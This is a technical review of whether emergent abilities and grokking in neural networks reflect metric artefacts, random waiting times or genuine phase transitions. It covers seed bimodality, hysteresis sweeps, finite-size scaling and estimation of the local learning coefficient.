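For an answer of $L = 5$ tokens, raising the per-token accuracy $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9 reduces the expected number of wrong tokens from 2.5 to 1.5 and then to 0.5. The accuracy on whole answers rises from 3% to 17% and then to 59%. The model improves by the same amount each time, but whole-answer accuracy makes the second improvement look three times as large as the first. Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect because a small shift in probability can change which option the model ranks highest.

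A small test set can make a model with low accuracy appear to lack an ability altogether. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1% will score exactly zero on 100 questions about nine times out of ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict metric but generated many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, and found that over 92% of the abilities labelled emergent on it appeared under two metrics, one for exact matches and one for multiple choice. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps in multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted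 probabilities. They claim that some reported emergent abilities are artefacts, but not that emergent abilities are impossible.

Other jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares checkpoints by their pretraining loss and reports that performance on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and C-Eval improves only once this loss falls below a certain value. The same threshold appears in accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score.

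Training many seeds allows a more direct check of whether a strict metric is merely exaggerating small differences. If it is, runs of the same size should form a single cluster under a smooth metric. For the addition task, Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, averaged over the test questions, and the runs still formed two clusters. The distribution of loss on MMLU answers across the Qwen copies also had more than one peak at 10% MMLU data. At 5%, the loss separated groups of poorly performing copies that had similar accuracy.

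To check that the peaks were not a chance irregularity, the researchers used Hartigan's dip test. It measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest distribution with a single peak:

$$D = \min_G \max_x \left| F_n(x) - G(x) \right| .$$

Here $F_n(x)$ is the share of the $n$ runs with a score of at most $x$, and $G$ ranges over all cumulative distributions with one peak. A large $D$ means that no single-peaked distribution fits well. For the Qwen copies at 10%, a single-peaked distribution would produce a $D$ this large with probability below 0.001. The test was also significant for question formation. The distribution of pretraining loss across 80 seeds had one smooth, nearly symmetric peak, so the clusters do not simply separate runs that trained well overall from runs that trained badly.

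This is good evidence that the metric isn't the whole explanation, although a continuous metric can still create clusters. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer follow a bell curve across seeds, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. In terms of probability, about two thirds of the runs then fall below 10% or above 90%. The finding is more convincing because the clusters appear on several scales, including accuracy and loss.

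The two sides also partly agree. The average over many seeds can improve smoothly with model size, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, while individual runs either have the ability or lack it. Berti and colleagues count bimodality across seeds among the discontinuities that remain under continuous metrics.

### Ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes

Independent pretraining runs exist for smaller language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the public Pythia models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All runs use the same settings and source text but differ in their initial weights and in the composition of their batches. Each run lasts 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each and has 154 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart for most of training.

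These runs had very similar average benchmark accuracy. Only two of the fifty were exceptions, and both were 410-million-parameter models with sudden spikes in their training loss. The runs' individual answers varied more. From about step 10,000, agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions was around 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same runs to study when individual abilities appear. In their main example, the model reads the numbers from 1 to 9, then from 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. They counted the ability as present if the correct token was the model's most likely prediction at the final checkpoint, then searched for the first checkpoint where this was true.

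All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned the task, but at smaller sizes some seeds never did. The successful runs learned it at widely different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. In the run the paper plots, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. This probability is a continuous measure, so the jump does not come from counting only the top prediction. Three other tasks gave similar results. In one of them, the model had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives an object, and most seeds had not learned to do this even at around the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters).

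To find out what had changed inside the network, the researchers looked at attention patterns, which specify how strongly each token draws on each earlier token. For each attention head, they took the pattern from the first checkpoint with the ability and inserted it into the checkpoint before, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. Inserting the patterns of up to 16 heads together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. In the counting example, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model should copy. Evidently, the rest of the earlier network could already use these patterns, although the network could not yet produce them.

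The intervention provides less evidence about how the patterns formed. The earlier checkpoint is at most 1,000 steps before the later one in this part of training, so the result covers only the end of the plateau. The result is also compatible with several mechanisms, including a barrier crossing and a saddle escape in which the last missing component grows slowly at first.

Most of the analysis uses one prompt per task, because performance emerged at different times on different prompts for the same task. An average over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually than the curve for any one of them. The models do seem to use partly the same mechanism across prompts. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 most influential heads for different copying prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as random sets would.

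Not every ability appears at a random time. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with three seeds each, and within each configuration the induction heads formed at nearly the same time. In contrast, *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) reports that success rates across 24 seeds had about nine times the variance that independent coin tosses would produce. Some seeds were consistently better than others on that task, so a run's success depended partly on something the seed had fixed, as well as on chance.

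### Two clusters from a stopping time

The existence of two clusters does not show that the network has two stable states. Suppose that every run will eventually acquire an ability through a sudden jump, and that the chance of jumping is the same at each step. The waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, and by step $t$ the share of runs that have jumped is

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/\tau},$$

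where $\tau$ is the mean waiting time. If $\tau$ is 100,000 steps and training stops at step 143,000, as in the Pythia runs, about 76% of runs succeed and 24% fail. If the jump itself takes 1,000 steps, only about one run in 400 will be in the middle of it when training stops. The final scores therefore form two clean clusters in accuracy and in loss alike, and with enough runs the dip test will reject a single peak. Yet every run was on its way to the same final state.

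This calculation does not depend on what causes the jumps, so saddle escapes with widely varying delays would split the runs in the same way.

The same assumption can reproduce the gradual growth in success with model size. In the following illustration, each larger model has half the mean waiting time of the one before:

| Mean waiting time (steps) | Runs that succeed by step 143,000 | Mean waiting time among those runs | Runs that succeed by step 286,000 |
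|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 30% | 67,000 | 51% |
| 200,000 | 51% | 63,000 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 55,000 | 94% |
| 50,000 | 94% | 41,000 | 99.7% |

The success rate rises steadily, and the most common outcome switches from failure to success near the second row, although no state has appeared, disappeared or become unstable. The third column shows that average emergence times can mislead. The true mean falls by a factor of eight, but the mean among successful runs falls by less than 40%, because the slowest runs are left out of the sample. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* acknowledges this problem in its formula for how training time grows with task difficulty, which it fits only to runs that succeeded before the limit.

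A waiting time can also explain part of the sudden onset of bimodality, though less well. Zero successes in 200 runs are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5%. The addition runs lasted at most 30,000 steps, so a mean waiting time of two million steps would look the same as a complete inability to learn. But if waiting time alone explained the onset at three layers, it would have to fall very steeply from one size to the next. A limit on capacity is a simpler explanation, especially for the single-layer counting networks, which failed at every width.

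Some of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments show how much a time limit can matter. They trained small transformers to predict the next state of a row of cells, where each cell depends only on its neighbours in the previous state. With 512 cells, no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention towards the correct cells, the models learned the same task almost at once. The models without this bias could therefore represent a solution but had not found the attention pattern in time.

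### Separating slow runs from trapped ones

The most obvious remedy is to train for longer. If the failed runs are merely late, their share should keep shrinking, as in the last column of the table. If some are permanently stuck, the share should level off above zero. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), all grokking runs with weight decay generalised within 200,000 steps, but the mean time ranged from 8,900 steps with a weight decay of 1.0 to about 147,000 with 0.1. None of the runs without weight decay had generalised by 50,000 steps, when their training stopped. Given how long the runs with weak weight decay took, this does not show that those without it never would have generalised.

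The results of longer training are harder to interpret if the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, declines during the run, as it did in all of Zhao and colleagues' runs and in the Pythia runs. Towards the end of such a run, the weights barely move, whether or not they have reached a stable state, so the success rate may level off only because late jumps have become less likely. Adding steps at the final learning rate would not solve this. The experimenter would have to repeat the runs with a longer schedule or keep the learning rate constant after an initial period.

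The waiting times contain more information than the final success rate. If a run has a constant chance of jumping at each step, it is most likely to jump right at the start, and about 6.7% of runs succeed in less than a tenth of the median time. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) looked for such early successes in a task called sparse parity. The network receives a string of random bits and has to report whether a few particular bits contain an odd or an even number of ones, without being told which bits matter. The error stays at the level of guessing for a long time and then drops quickly. Random search should have produced tens of thousands of very early successes in their million trials. They observed none near the start, although some runs took much longer than the median.

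According to their theoretical analysis, early successes are absent because gradient descent steadily strengthens the weights for the relevant bits, but this barely affects the error until late in the run. The absence of early successes rules out a constant chance of success from the first step, but it doesn't rule out a barrier. A network might have to learn something else before it reaches the barrier, or cross several barriers in a row, and very early successes would be rare in both cases. Experimenters should therefore measure the time to success from when the run reaches the plateau.

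*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) also provides evidence of gradual preparation. In a post-hoc analysis of 80 runs, a precursor appeared at about 84% of the time to emergence, a regularity that memoryless jumps would not produce. A wide spread of waiting times, however, is weak evidence for any one mechanism. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) found substantial differences between three seeds and describes them as normal for a saddle escape, because the weights take a random amount of time to line up with a shallow direction of descent. The ten Pythia seeds per size are too few to determine the shape of the distribution, particularly where some never succeeded.

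Restarts can separate these possibilities with fewer pretraining runs. The experimenter takes a checkpoint from the plateau and trains many copies with different batch orders. If the jump is memoryless, the copies will jump at widely different times, and copies of a late checkpoint will take as long on average as copies of an early one. For example, if the mean wait is 100,000 steps, a run that has not jumped after 143,000 steps will still need another 100,000 on average. If the network has been making hidden progress, copies of the same checkpoint should jump at similar times, and copies of later checkpoints should need fewer steps.

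Barak and colleagues repeatedly trained networks on sparse parity from the same initial weights with different random batches. Runs that shared initial weights learned the task at similar times, while runs with different initial weights learned it at quite different times. For this task, the initial weights therefore determine most of the delay, and the randomness of the batches matters little. This fits escape from a saddle much better than a random crossing of a barrier.

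When a network must cross a real barrier, the time of the transition varies randomly between seeds. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) showed this in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* by restarting small linear networks from a known metastable state, with 50 seeds per setting. The mean waiting time before escape grew exponentially as the noise weakened.

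Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Baherwani and colleagues report restarting runs from plateau checkpoints, so their clusters could contain late runs, trapped runs or both. The Pythia runs would suit this test because van der Wal and colleagues released the checkpoints and the shuffled data. Even if a run stayed trapped after many restarts, that would establish only a metastable state at one setting, not a discontinuous transition.

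## Varying a setting and the size of the network

To find out whether a transition is discontinuous, experimenters have to change the control parameter and see whether the network's state depends on the direction of the change. They can also change the size of the network, because fluctuations grow with size at different rates near continuous and discontinuous transitions.

### Raising and lowering weight decay

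To test for hysteresis, the experimenter starts with a network trained without weight decay and raises the weight decay $\beta$ in small steps until the network has lost everything it had learned. At each step, the experimenter continues training from the current weights until the network settles, then records the order parameter. The experimenter then lowers $\beta$ through the same values, again starting each run from the previous solution. If two states are stable over some range of $\beta$, the two sweeps give different results there, as they do for the three-weight chain. Training from new random weights at every value of $\beta$ shows which state ordinary training reaches.

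Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, compared an upward sweep of $\beta$ with fresh starts. They trained small sigmoid networks on 10,000 Gaussian samples in which two inputs predict the output almost perfectly. With one hidden layer, the error rose smoothly as $\beta$ increased, and the weights moved continuously towards zero. With two hidden layers, both the error and the weights jumped. The paper's abstract swaps these two results. Data with two outputs instead of one produced a second transition.

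When Ersoy and Wiesner started each two-layer network from new random weights, the transition moved to a lower $\beta$. Near the transition, some runs learned the task while others ended near zero. They call this shift hysteresis, but they don't say how large it is or report a downward sweep.

Two coexisting states would produce this shift and this mix of outcomes, but slow training could too. If fresh runs of the two-weight chain stop after 10 units of time, as in the earlier example, its continuous transition seems to lie near $\beta = 0.72$ instead of 1, and varied starting weights give mixed results close to that value. Longer training would remove the shift in the chain, but not in a network with two stable states. The stronger evidence in the 2025 paper is that the same upward sweep produced a jump with two hidden layers but not with one.

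Ersoy, Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, gradually increased weight decay in networks that classify MNIST's handwritten digits. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 sigmoid units. The error followed the same curve in three networks with different trained weights, with five pronounced jumps and some smaller ones. At each pronounced jump, the networks lost the ability to recognise particular digits. The jumps occurred at the same values of weight decay when the researchers raised the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.015. A higher learning rate makes the network settle faster and adds noise, so neither slow settling nor noise seems to have determined where the jumps occurred.

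Without a downward sweep, these results do not show the range over which two states coexist. Each jump probably happens where the current state becomes unstable, not where it stops being the best one. Near the fourth jump, Ersoy and colleagues also found directions in which the error curves downwards, so only weight decay keeps the network from moving along them. Such directions are expected near a stability limit, but the two-weight chain also has them near its continuous transition.

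### Sweeps that are too fast

A full sweep in both directions can also mislead. Close to a continuous transition, the network settles slowly, so its state lags behind the changing control parameter. The lag shifts the upward and downward curves in opposite directions, so they form a loop even though only one state is stable at each value of the parameter.

In the two-weight chain, for example, if $\beta$ rises by 0.01 per unit of time, the learned strength is still about 0.056 at $\beta = 1$, where its settled value is zero. If $\beta$ falls at the same speed, and noise keeps the learned strength at about 0.001 until the chain passes the transition, the strength reaches half its settled value only at $\beta \approx 0.76$. When both sweeps are a hundred times slower, the strength at $\beta = 1$ is about 0.0056 on the way up, and the strength reaches half its settled value at $\beta \approx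 0.98$ on the way down. The loop shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the speed.

Repeating the sweep more slowly can therefore help tell the two apart. At a continuous transition the loop should shrink towards zero width, while at a discontinuous one it should approach a fixed width. Noise complicates this, because a very slow sweep gives it time to carry the network over the barrier, so the loop at a discontinuous transition shrinks too. It should shrink much more gradually, however, because the waiting time grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, and a tenfold slower sweep lets the network cross barriers that are only slightly higher.

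### Noise-driven escape and grokking

In their 2026 study of grokking, Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately used weight decay to put networks into a metastable state. Their network was linear, with two hidden layers and 170 parameters, and the data contained two features of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. In a sweep of $\beta$, the weaker feature disappeared at 0.36 and the stronger one at 0.42. They trained a network at $\beta = 0.361$, where it kept only the stronger feature, and then reduced $\beta$ to 0.32. The network then took about 5,500 epochs (passes through the data) to learn the weaker feature. A network that had lost both features needed more than 10,000 epochs to recover them, while networks with random initial weights learned both in about 10 epochs.

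Ersoy and Wiesner explain the delay with a law from chemistry and physics for escape over a barrier. If $\Delta E$ is the height of the barrier and $T$ the strength of the noise, the mean waiting time $\tau$ follows

$$\ln \tau = \text{constant} + \frac{\Delta E}{T}, \qquad T \propto \frac{\eta}{B},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $B$ the batch size. Larger steps and smaller batches both add noise. The logarithm of the waiting time should therefore rise in a straight line with $B/\eta$. If the barrier term is 5 at one setting, halving the learning rate raises it to 10 and makes the wait about 150 times longer.

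They tested this at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 seeds each, and a straight line fitted the results with an $R^2$ of 0.991. This is weaker support than it seems, because a process without a barrier also takes ten times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate, and a straight line through five such points would have an $R^2$ of about 0.91. The batch size was 64 throughout. Varying it would be a cleaner test, because it changes the noise without changing the length of each step.

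The height of the barrier does not match the theory either. The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, while the researchers calculated 0.003. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move. But in their formula, this correction adds a term that does not depend on the noise, so it shifts the line without changing its slope. The calculated value is also doubtful, because their expression for the loss gives a barrier of about 0.028 at the stated settings.

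The value of $\beta$ in those settings is also a problem. For a feature of strength 0.8 in this kind of network, the learned and unlearned states have equal loss at $\beta \approx 0.295$, and the learned state disappears at about 0.351. At $\beta = 0.32$, the learned state should therefore be metastable, whereas the paper assumes it has the lowest loss. A figure caption gives $\beta$ as 0.03, where the learned state would clearly have the lowest loss, but the main text and the appendix give 0.32.

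Ersoy and Wiesner trained a trapped network on only 25 examples, with $\beta = 0.0025$, to reproduce the usual grokking curve. The test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs and then dropped close to it. But with a batch size of 64, every batch would contain all 25 examples, unless the batches were drawn with repetition. There would then be no batch noise to drive an escape, and something else would have to explain the delay, such as the weights growing slowly from very small values.

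The model also differs from grokking as Power and colleagues observed it. Their network had already fitted the training data during the plateau, whereas a linear network in this experiment cannot memorise its examples, and its training error falls when it escapes the metastable state. Their runs also started from random weights, which led to fast learning in the linear model, so the theory would have to explain how an ordinary run enters the metastable state. For nonlinear networks, Ersoy and Wiesner base their argument on similar jumps under weight decay, but they did not measure escape times. The study supports noise-driven escape as a possible cause of grokking-like delays, but it does not show that it causes them in transformers.

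### How fluctuations grow with size

Hysteresis can be hard to measure if noise closes the loop or if the network takes too long to settle. The size of the fluctuations offers another test. In a system with $N$ components, the susceptibility is $N$ times the variance of the order parameter $m$:

$$\chi = N\left(\langle m^2\rangle - \langle m\rangle^2\right).$$

The angle brackets stand for averages over repeated measurements, and $m$ is an average over the components. If the components fluctuate independently, the variance of $m$ falls as $1/N$, so $\chi$ does not depend on $N$. A susceptibility that grows with $N$ means that many components fluctuate together. (Singular learning theory uses "susceptibility" for a different quantity.)

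At a discontinuous transition, the system is sometimes in one state and sometimes in the other. If both are equally probable and have order parameters $m_1$ and $m_2$, the variance is $(m_1 - m_2)^2/4$ however large the system is, so

$$\chi \approx \frac{N(m_1-m_2)^2}{4}.$$

At a continuous transition, there is only one state, but the force that normally holds $m$ near zero disappears. Away from the transition, the cost of a deviation is proportional to $m^2$. At the transition this term vanishes and the next one, proportional to $m^4$, takes over. The probability of a deviation is then

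$$P(m) \propto e^{-cNm^4},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Typical values of $m$ shrink only as $N^{-1/4}$, so the variance shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ and the susceptibility grows as $\sqrt{N}$. This holds in mean-field systems, in which each component responds to the average of all the others instead of only to its neighbours.

For the standard mean-field magnet, $c$ is $1/12$. The table compares it with two coexisting states whose order parameters differ by 1:

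| | $\chi$ at $N = 100$ | $\chi$ at $N = 10{,}000$ | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent components with variance 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Mean-field continuous transition | 12 | 117 | Tenfold |
| Two coexisting states | 25 | 2,500 | Hundredfold |

A measurement at $N = 100$ alone would hardly separate the last two rows, but their values grow with $N$ at clearly different rates. The width of the peak also separates them, because the range of settings with large fluctuations narrows as $1/\sqrt{N}$ at the continuous transition and as $1/N$ where two states coexist. In a crossover, the peak stops growing once the system is large enough.

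This test assumes the system has had time to settle. If an experimenter measures the variance across seeds, any split of the runs into two fixed clusters makes $\chi$ grow like $N$, even if one cluster consists only of runs that have yet to make the transition.

The Binder cumulant is another way to compare sizes. It measures the shape of the distribution of $m$ instead of its width:

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}.$$

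$U$ is 0 for a bell curve centered on zero and 2/3 for two narrow clusters at $+m_0$ and $-m_0$. At a continuous transition, changing $N$ rescales the distribution without changing its shape, so $U$ has the same value at every size, about 0.27 in the mean-field magnet. Curves of $U$ for different sizes therefore cross there, and an experimenter can locate the transition without knowing how fast the fluctuations grow.

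At a discontinuous transition, measurements can cluster at zero as well as at $+m_0$ and $-m_0$. If one measurement in ten falls in the outer clusters, then $U = 1 - 10/3 \approx -2.3$. The curve of $U$ dips below zero near the transition, and the dip deepens as the system grows.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines

Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024) combined most of these tests in *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*. They trained restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn a probability for every possible data point, such as an image. A machine has a layer of visible units, one for each pixel, and a layer of hidden units, connected by weights. They could freeze the weights at any point in training and draw as many samples from the machine as they needed. The fluctuations in these samples correspond directly to those of a physical system at a fixed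 temperature.

The control parameter was the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which measures the strength of its dominant direction and grows during training. The order parameter measured how far the samples lie along that direction. Early in training, the samples form a single cloud around zero. At the transition, the cloud splits into two clusters that move apart continuously, like the two directions of magnetisation in cooling iron. For machines without biases (constant terms added to each unit), the theory predicts the split at a singular value of 4.

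Bachtis and colleagues varied the size by resizing MNIST images to between 14 × 14 and 56 × 56 pixels and increasing the number of hidden units from 250 to 4,000. They defined $N$ as the square root of the product of the numbers of visible and hidden units, so it grew sixteenfold, from about 220 to 3,540. The peak in susceptibility should grow fourfold at a mean-field continuous transition and sixteenfold if two states coexist. They rescaled the curves with the mean-field exponents, which they had fixed in advance, and adjusted only the position of the transition. The curves matched near the transition, especially for the larger machines. The researchers found similar agreement with photographs of faces and with human genetic data.

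The best-fitting positions were 4.45 for MNIST, 4 for the faces and 5.25 for the genetic data. Bachtis and colleagues had expected the biases to raise the value somewhat. The time the sampling process took to become independent of its starting point also grew near the transition as the theory predicts.

They also looked for hysteresis along the training path. They saved about 1,000 versions of a machine and carried a set of samples from the least trained version to the most trained and back, running 1,000 sampling steps at each. The two directions gave the same results near the transition, as expected for a continuous transition, which agrees with the size scaling.

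The paper does report hysteresis loops, but in a different experiment. The researchers took trained machines, whose samples already formed two clusters, and added a field, an extra term that favours one cluster over the other. When they slowly reversed the field, the samples stayed in the old cluster for a while and then jumped. Magnetised iron does the same when an external magnetic field reverses. The loops show that the trained machine has two coexisting states, but they do not show that the learning transition is discontinuous.

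Later in training, the susceptibility peaked again each time the machine learned another direction, at a singular value close to that of the first peak. Bachtis and colleagues describe this as a cascade of continuous transitions. The evidence is strongest for the first transition, the only one for which they report size scaling.

### A transition that the loss does not show

Later work has applied size scaling to networks trained to map inputs to target outputs. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear student network that learns to imitate a linear teacher network. The teacher's weight matrix contains a single direction, while the student starts with random weights. The order parameter is the squared overlap between the teacher's direction and the dominant direction of the student's weights. The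 control parameter is the step size, or learning rate, $\epsilon$.

After one update, the overlap should be zero below a critical step size and rise continuously above it. The critical step size is about 0.46 for a network with half as many outputs as inputs and initial weights of standard scale. Park and colleagues computed the Binder cumulant for networks with 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 outputs, keeping the ratio of outputs to inputs fixed. The four curves crossed at the predicted step size. The reference values above do not apply because their order parameter is a square and cannot be negative. Their cumulant should approach about −2.9 below the transition instead of 0, so a negative value is not a sign of discontinuity here.

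The critical step size falls as training continues, because each update shrinks the random part of the weights. A network with a smaller step size therefore goes through the same transition later, so training time can act as a control parameter in this model. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives a transition at about step 61.

The loss, however, does not change abruptly, because each update multiplies the difference between student and teacher by $1 - \epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the loss falls by about 2% per step before, during and after the transition. The weights can therefore undergo a continuous transition without any sudden improvement in performance. Park and colleagues consider it unclear which class of transitions, if any single one, applies to practical networks.

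### Claims of criticality at grokking

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, claims to have found critical behaviour at the moment of grokking. The study trains networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, with six seeds each, on XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. It trains and evaluates the networks on all four possible inputs. Wang acknowledges that the experiment therefore contains an abrupt improvement but no delayed generalisation. The improvement is abrupt partly because accuracy on four inputs can take only five values.

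The quantity that Wang scales with size is neither accuracy nor loss. At each training step, the method places all parameters on an artificial graph that ignores the layers of the network. Every parameter whose gradient is among the largest 10% passes 30% of that gradient to its neighbours on the graph. This can push the neighbours over the threshold, so that they pass on part of theirs, and the process continues for up to 20 rounds. Wang counts the updates in each of these cascades and fits the size of the largest to

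$$s_{\max} \propto N^D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters.

The exponent $D$ rises from 0.90 before the improvement to 1.20 after it. Over the whole range of sizes, the largest cascade grows about 18-fold in the first phase and 47-fold in the second. With random, uncorrelated gradients, $D$ is 0.99. The difference between the two phases persists when Wang leaves out any one size, so something about the gradients seems to change when the network learns the task.

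It is less clear that this change is a phase transition. A threshold set at the top 10% selects a number of parameters proportional to $N$ in every network, so an exponent near 1 is unsurprising. Correlations should be strongest at a critical point and weaker on either side, but here $D$ passes through the value for uncorrelated gradients and stays high afterwards. The study does not report a peak in the susceptibility of an order parameter that describes what the network can do, or a test for coexisting states.

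The cascades also alter training, because each update uses the redistributed gradients, which point about 30 degrees away from the original ones. Wang cites a companion study in which $D$ crosses 1 in the same way when the cascades do not affect training, and in a transformer that learns modular addition with separate test data. Those results would answer the objections about XOR and interference with training, but they would not show that $D$ measures the approach to a critical point or that a change in $D$ causes the network to generalise.

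### What plays the role of size

In a magnet, $N$ is the number of atoms, and adding atoms leaves the material the same. No single quantity plays this role in every neural network. Bachtis and colleagues increased the numbers of visible and hidden units together while keeping the statistics of the data similar. Park and colleagues increased the dimensions of the weight matrix in a fixed ratio. In both cases, the order parameter describes a direction shared by all the units, and its fluctuations shrink as the number of units grows. Wang enlarged only the hidden layer and kept the task at two inputs and four examples.

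Adding parameters does not always make a transition sharper. In the deep linear networks described earlier, each feature has a barrier that depends on the feature's strength, the depth of the network and the weight decay. Once the hidden layers are wide enough to represent every feature, adding units does not change this barrier. If training noise acts like heat, the ratio $B/\eta$ plays a role closer to that of $N$ here, because raising this ratio lowers the noise, which makes the better state more probable relative to the other. But lower noise also makes crossing the barrier take exponentially longer, so most runs may never reach the better state.

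The number of training examples could also serve as $N$. In calculations that assign a probability to each possible set of weights, it multiplies the difference in average loss between two states, so it plays the same role as size in a physical system. But an experimenter who varies the amount of data as the control parameter cannot also use it as $N$.

The same difficulty arises when researchers compare language models of different sizes. If an ability is missing at one size and present at the next, model size is the control parameter. To test whether the jump sharpens in a larger system, they would need to hold model size fixed and increase some other measure of the system's size, and it is not obvious what that should be. Without such a measure, they cannot use finite-size scaling to tell whether an emergent ability marks a discontinuous transition, a continuous one or a crossover.

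## Estimating the local learning coefficient during training

Training many seeds or sweeping a control parameter takes a lot of compute for a large model, but researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) from the saved checkpoints of a single run, without knowing in advance which ability to test. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter values produce the same behaviour.

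### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

Consider a local minimum of the loss and all nearby parameter values whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a small tolerance $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ falls, the volume $V$ of this set shrinks approximately as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC. (At some minima, the law has an extra factor that depends on $\log \epsilon$.)

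For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, the tolerated values run from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. The LLC is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. Reducing the tolerance $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the first interval ten times shorter, but the second only about three times shorter.

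With $d$ weights and a loss that rises quadratically in every direction, the LLC is $d/2$. A direction in which the loss does not change contributes nothing. A low LLC therefore means that in many directions the loss stays constant or rises more slowly than a quadratic, which researchers call degeneracy. The steepness of a quadratic does not affect the LLC, so $w^2$ and $100w^2$ both have an LLC of 1/2. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Local Learning Coefficient* that any smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the LLC unchanged.

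### Drawing samples near a checkpoint

Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large network. Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from the loss of randomly sampled networks near the checkpoint $w^*$:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\langle L\rangle - L(w^*)\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the loss and $\langle L\rangle$ is its average over the samples. In this formula $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, not the strength of weight decay. The probability of drawing a network with weights $w$ is proportional to

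$$\exp\left(-n\beta L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The first term favours networks with a low loss. The second, with localisation strength $\gamma$, keeps the samples close to the checkpoint. If the second term is negligible, samples have an average loss of $1/(2n\beta)$ under the loss $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ under $w^4$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives the correct learning coefficients, 1/2 and 1/4. The standard choice is $\beta = 1/\log n$. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) derives this choice from a theorem by Watanabe, under which the estimate becomes unbiased as $n$ grows.

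To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. A copy of the network starts at the checkpoint. At each step, the sampler computes the gradient on a small batch of data, moves the copy slightly downhill, pulls it slightly back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise to every weight:

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\Big) + \text{noise of variance } \eta .$$

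The sampler records the loss at each step, often discards the values from the first steps, and averages the rest, usually over several independent walks from the same checkpoint.

The experimenter has to choose the step size $\eta$, the temperature, the localisation strength, the batch size, and the number and length of the walks. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) show three ways a poor choice ruins the estimate. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate explodes. If the step size is too small, the walk ends before the estimate has settled. If the localisation is too weak, the walk moves to a better solution elsewhere. Settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints.

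Researchers can check their estimates on deep linear networks, because mathematicians have worked out the exact learning coefficients for these networks. Lau and colleagues recovered these values accurately in networks with up to 100 million parameters, including at minima found by ordinary training. The exact values are not known for most nonlinear networks.

### Why the preferred state can switch

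Bayesian learning starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities with each example. After $n$ examples, the probability of a region around a minimum is roughly $e^{-nL}$ times the volume of the parameters whose loss lies within about $1/n$ of the minimum. This volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the region's free energy,

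$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n .$$

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. With little data, this can be a simple region with a low LLC, even if its loss is higher. As $n$ grows, the loss term increases faster than the LLC term, and a more accurate but more complex region becomes the most probable.

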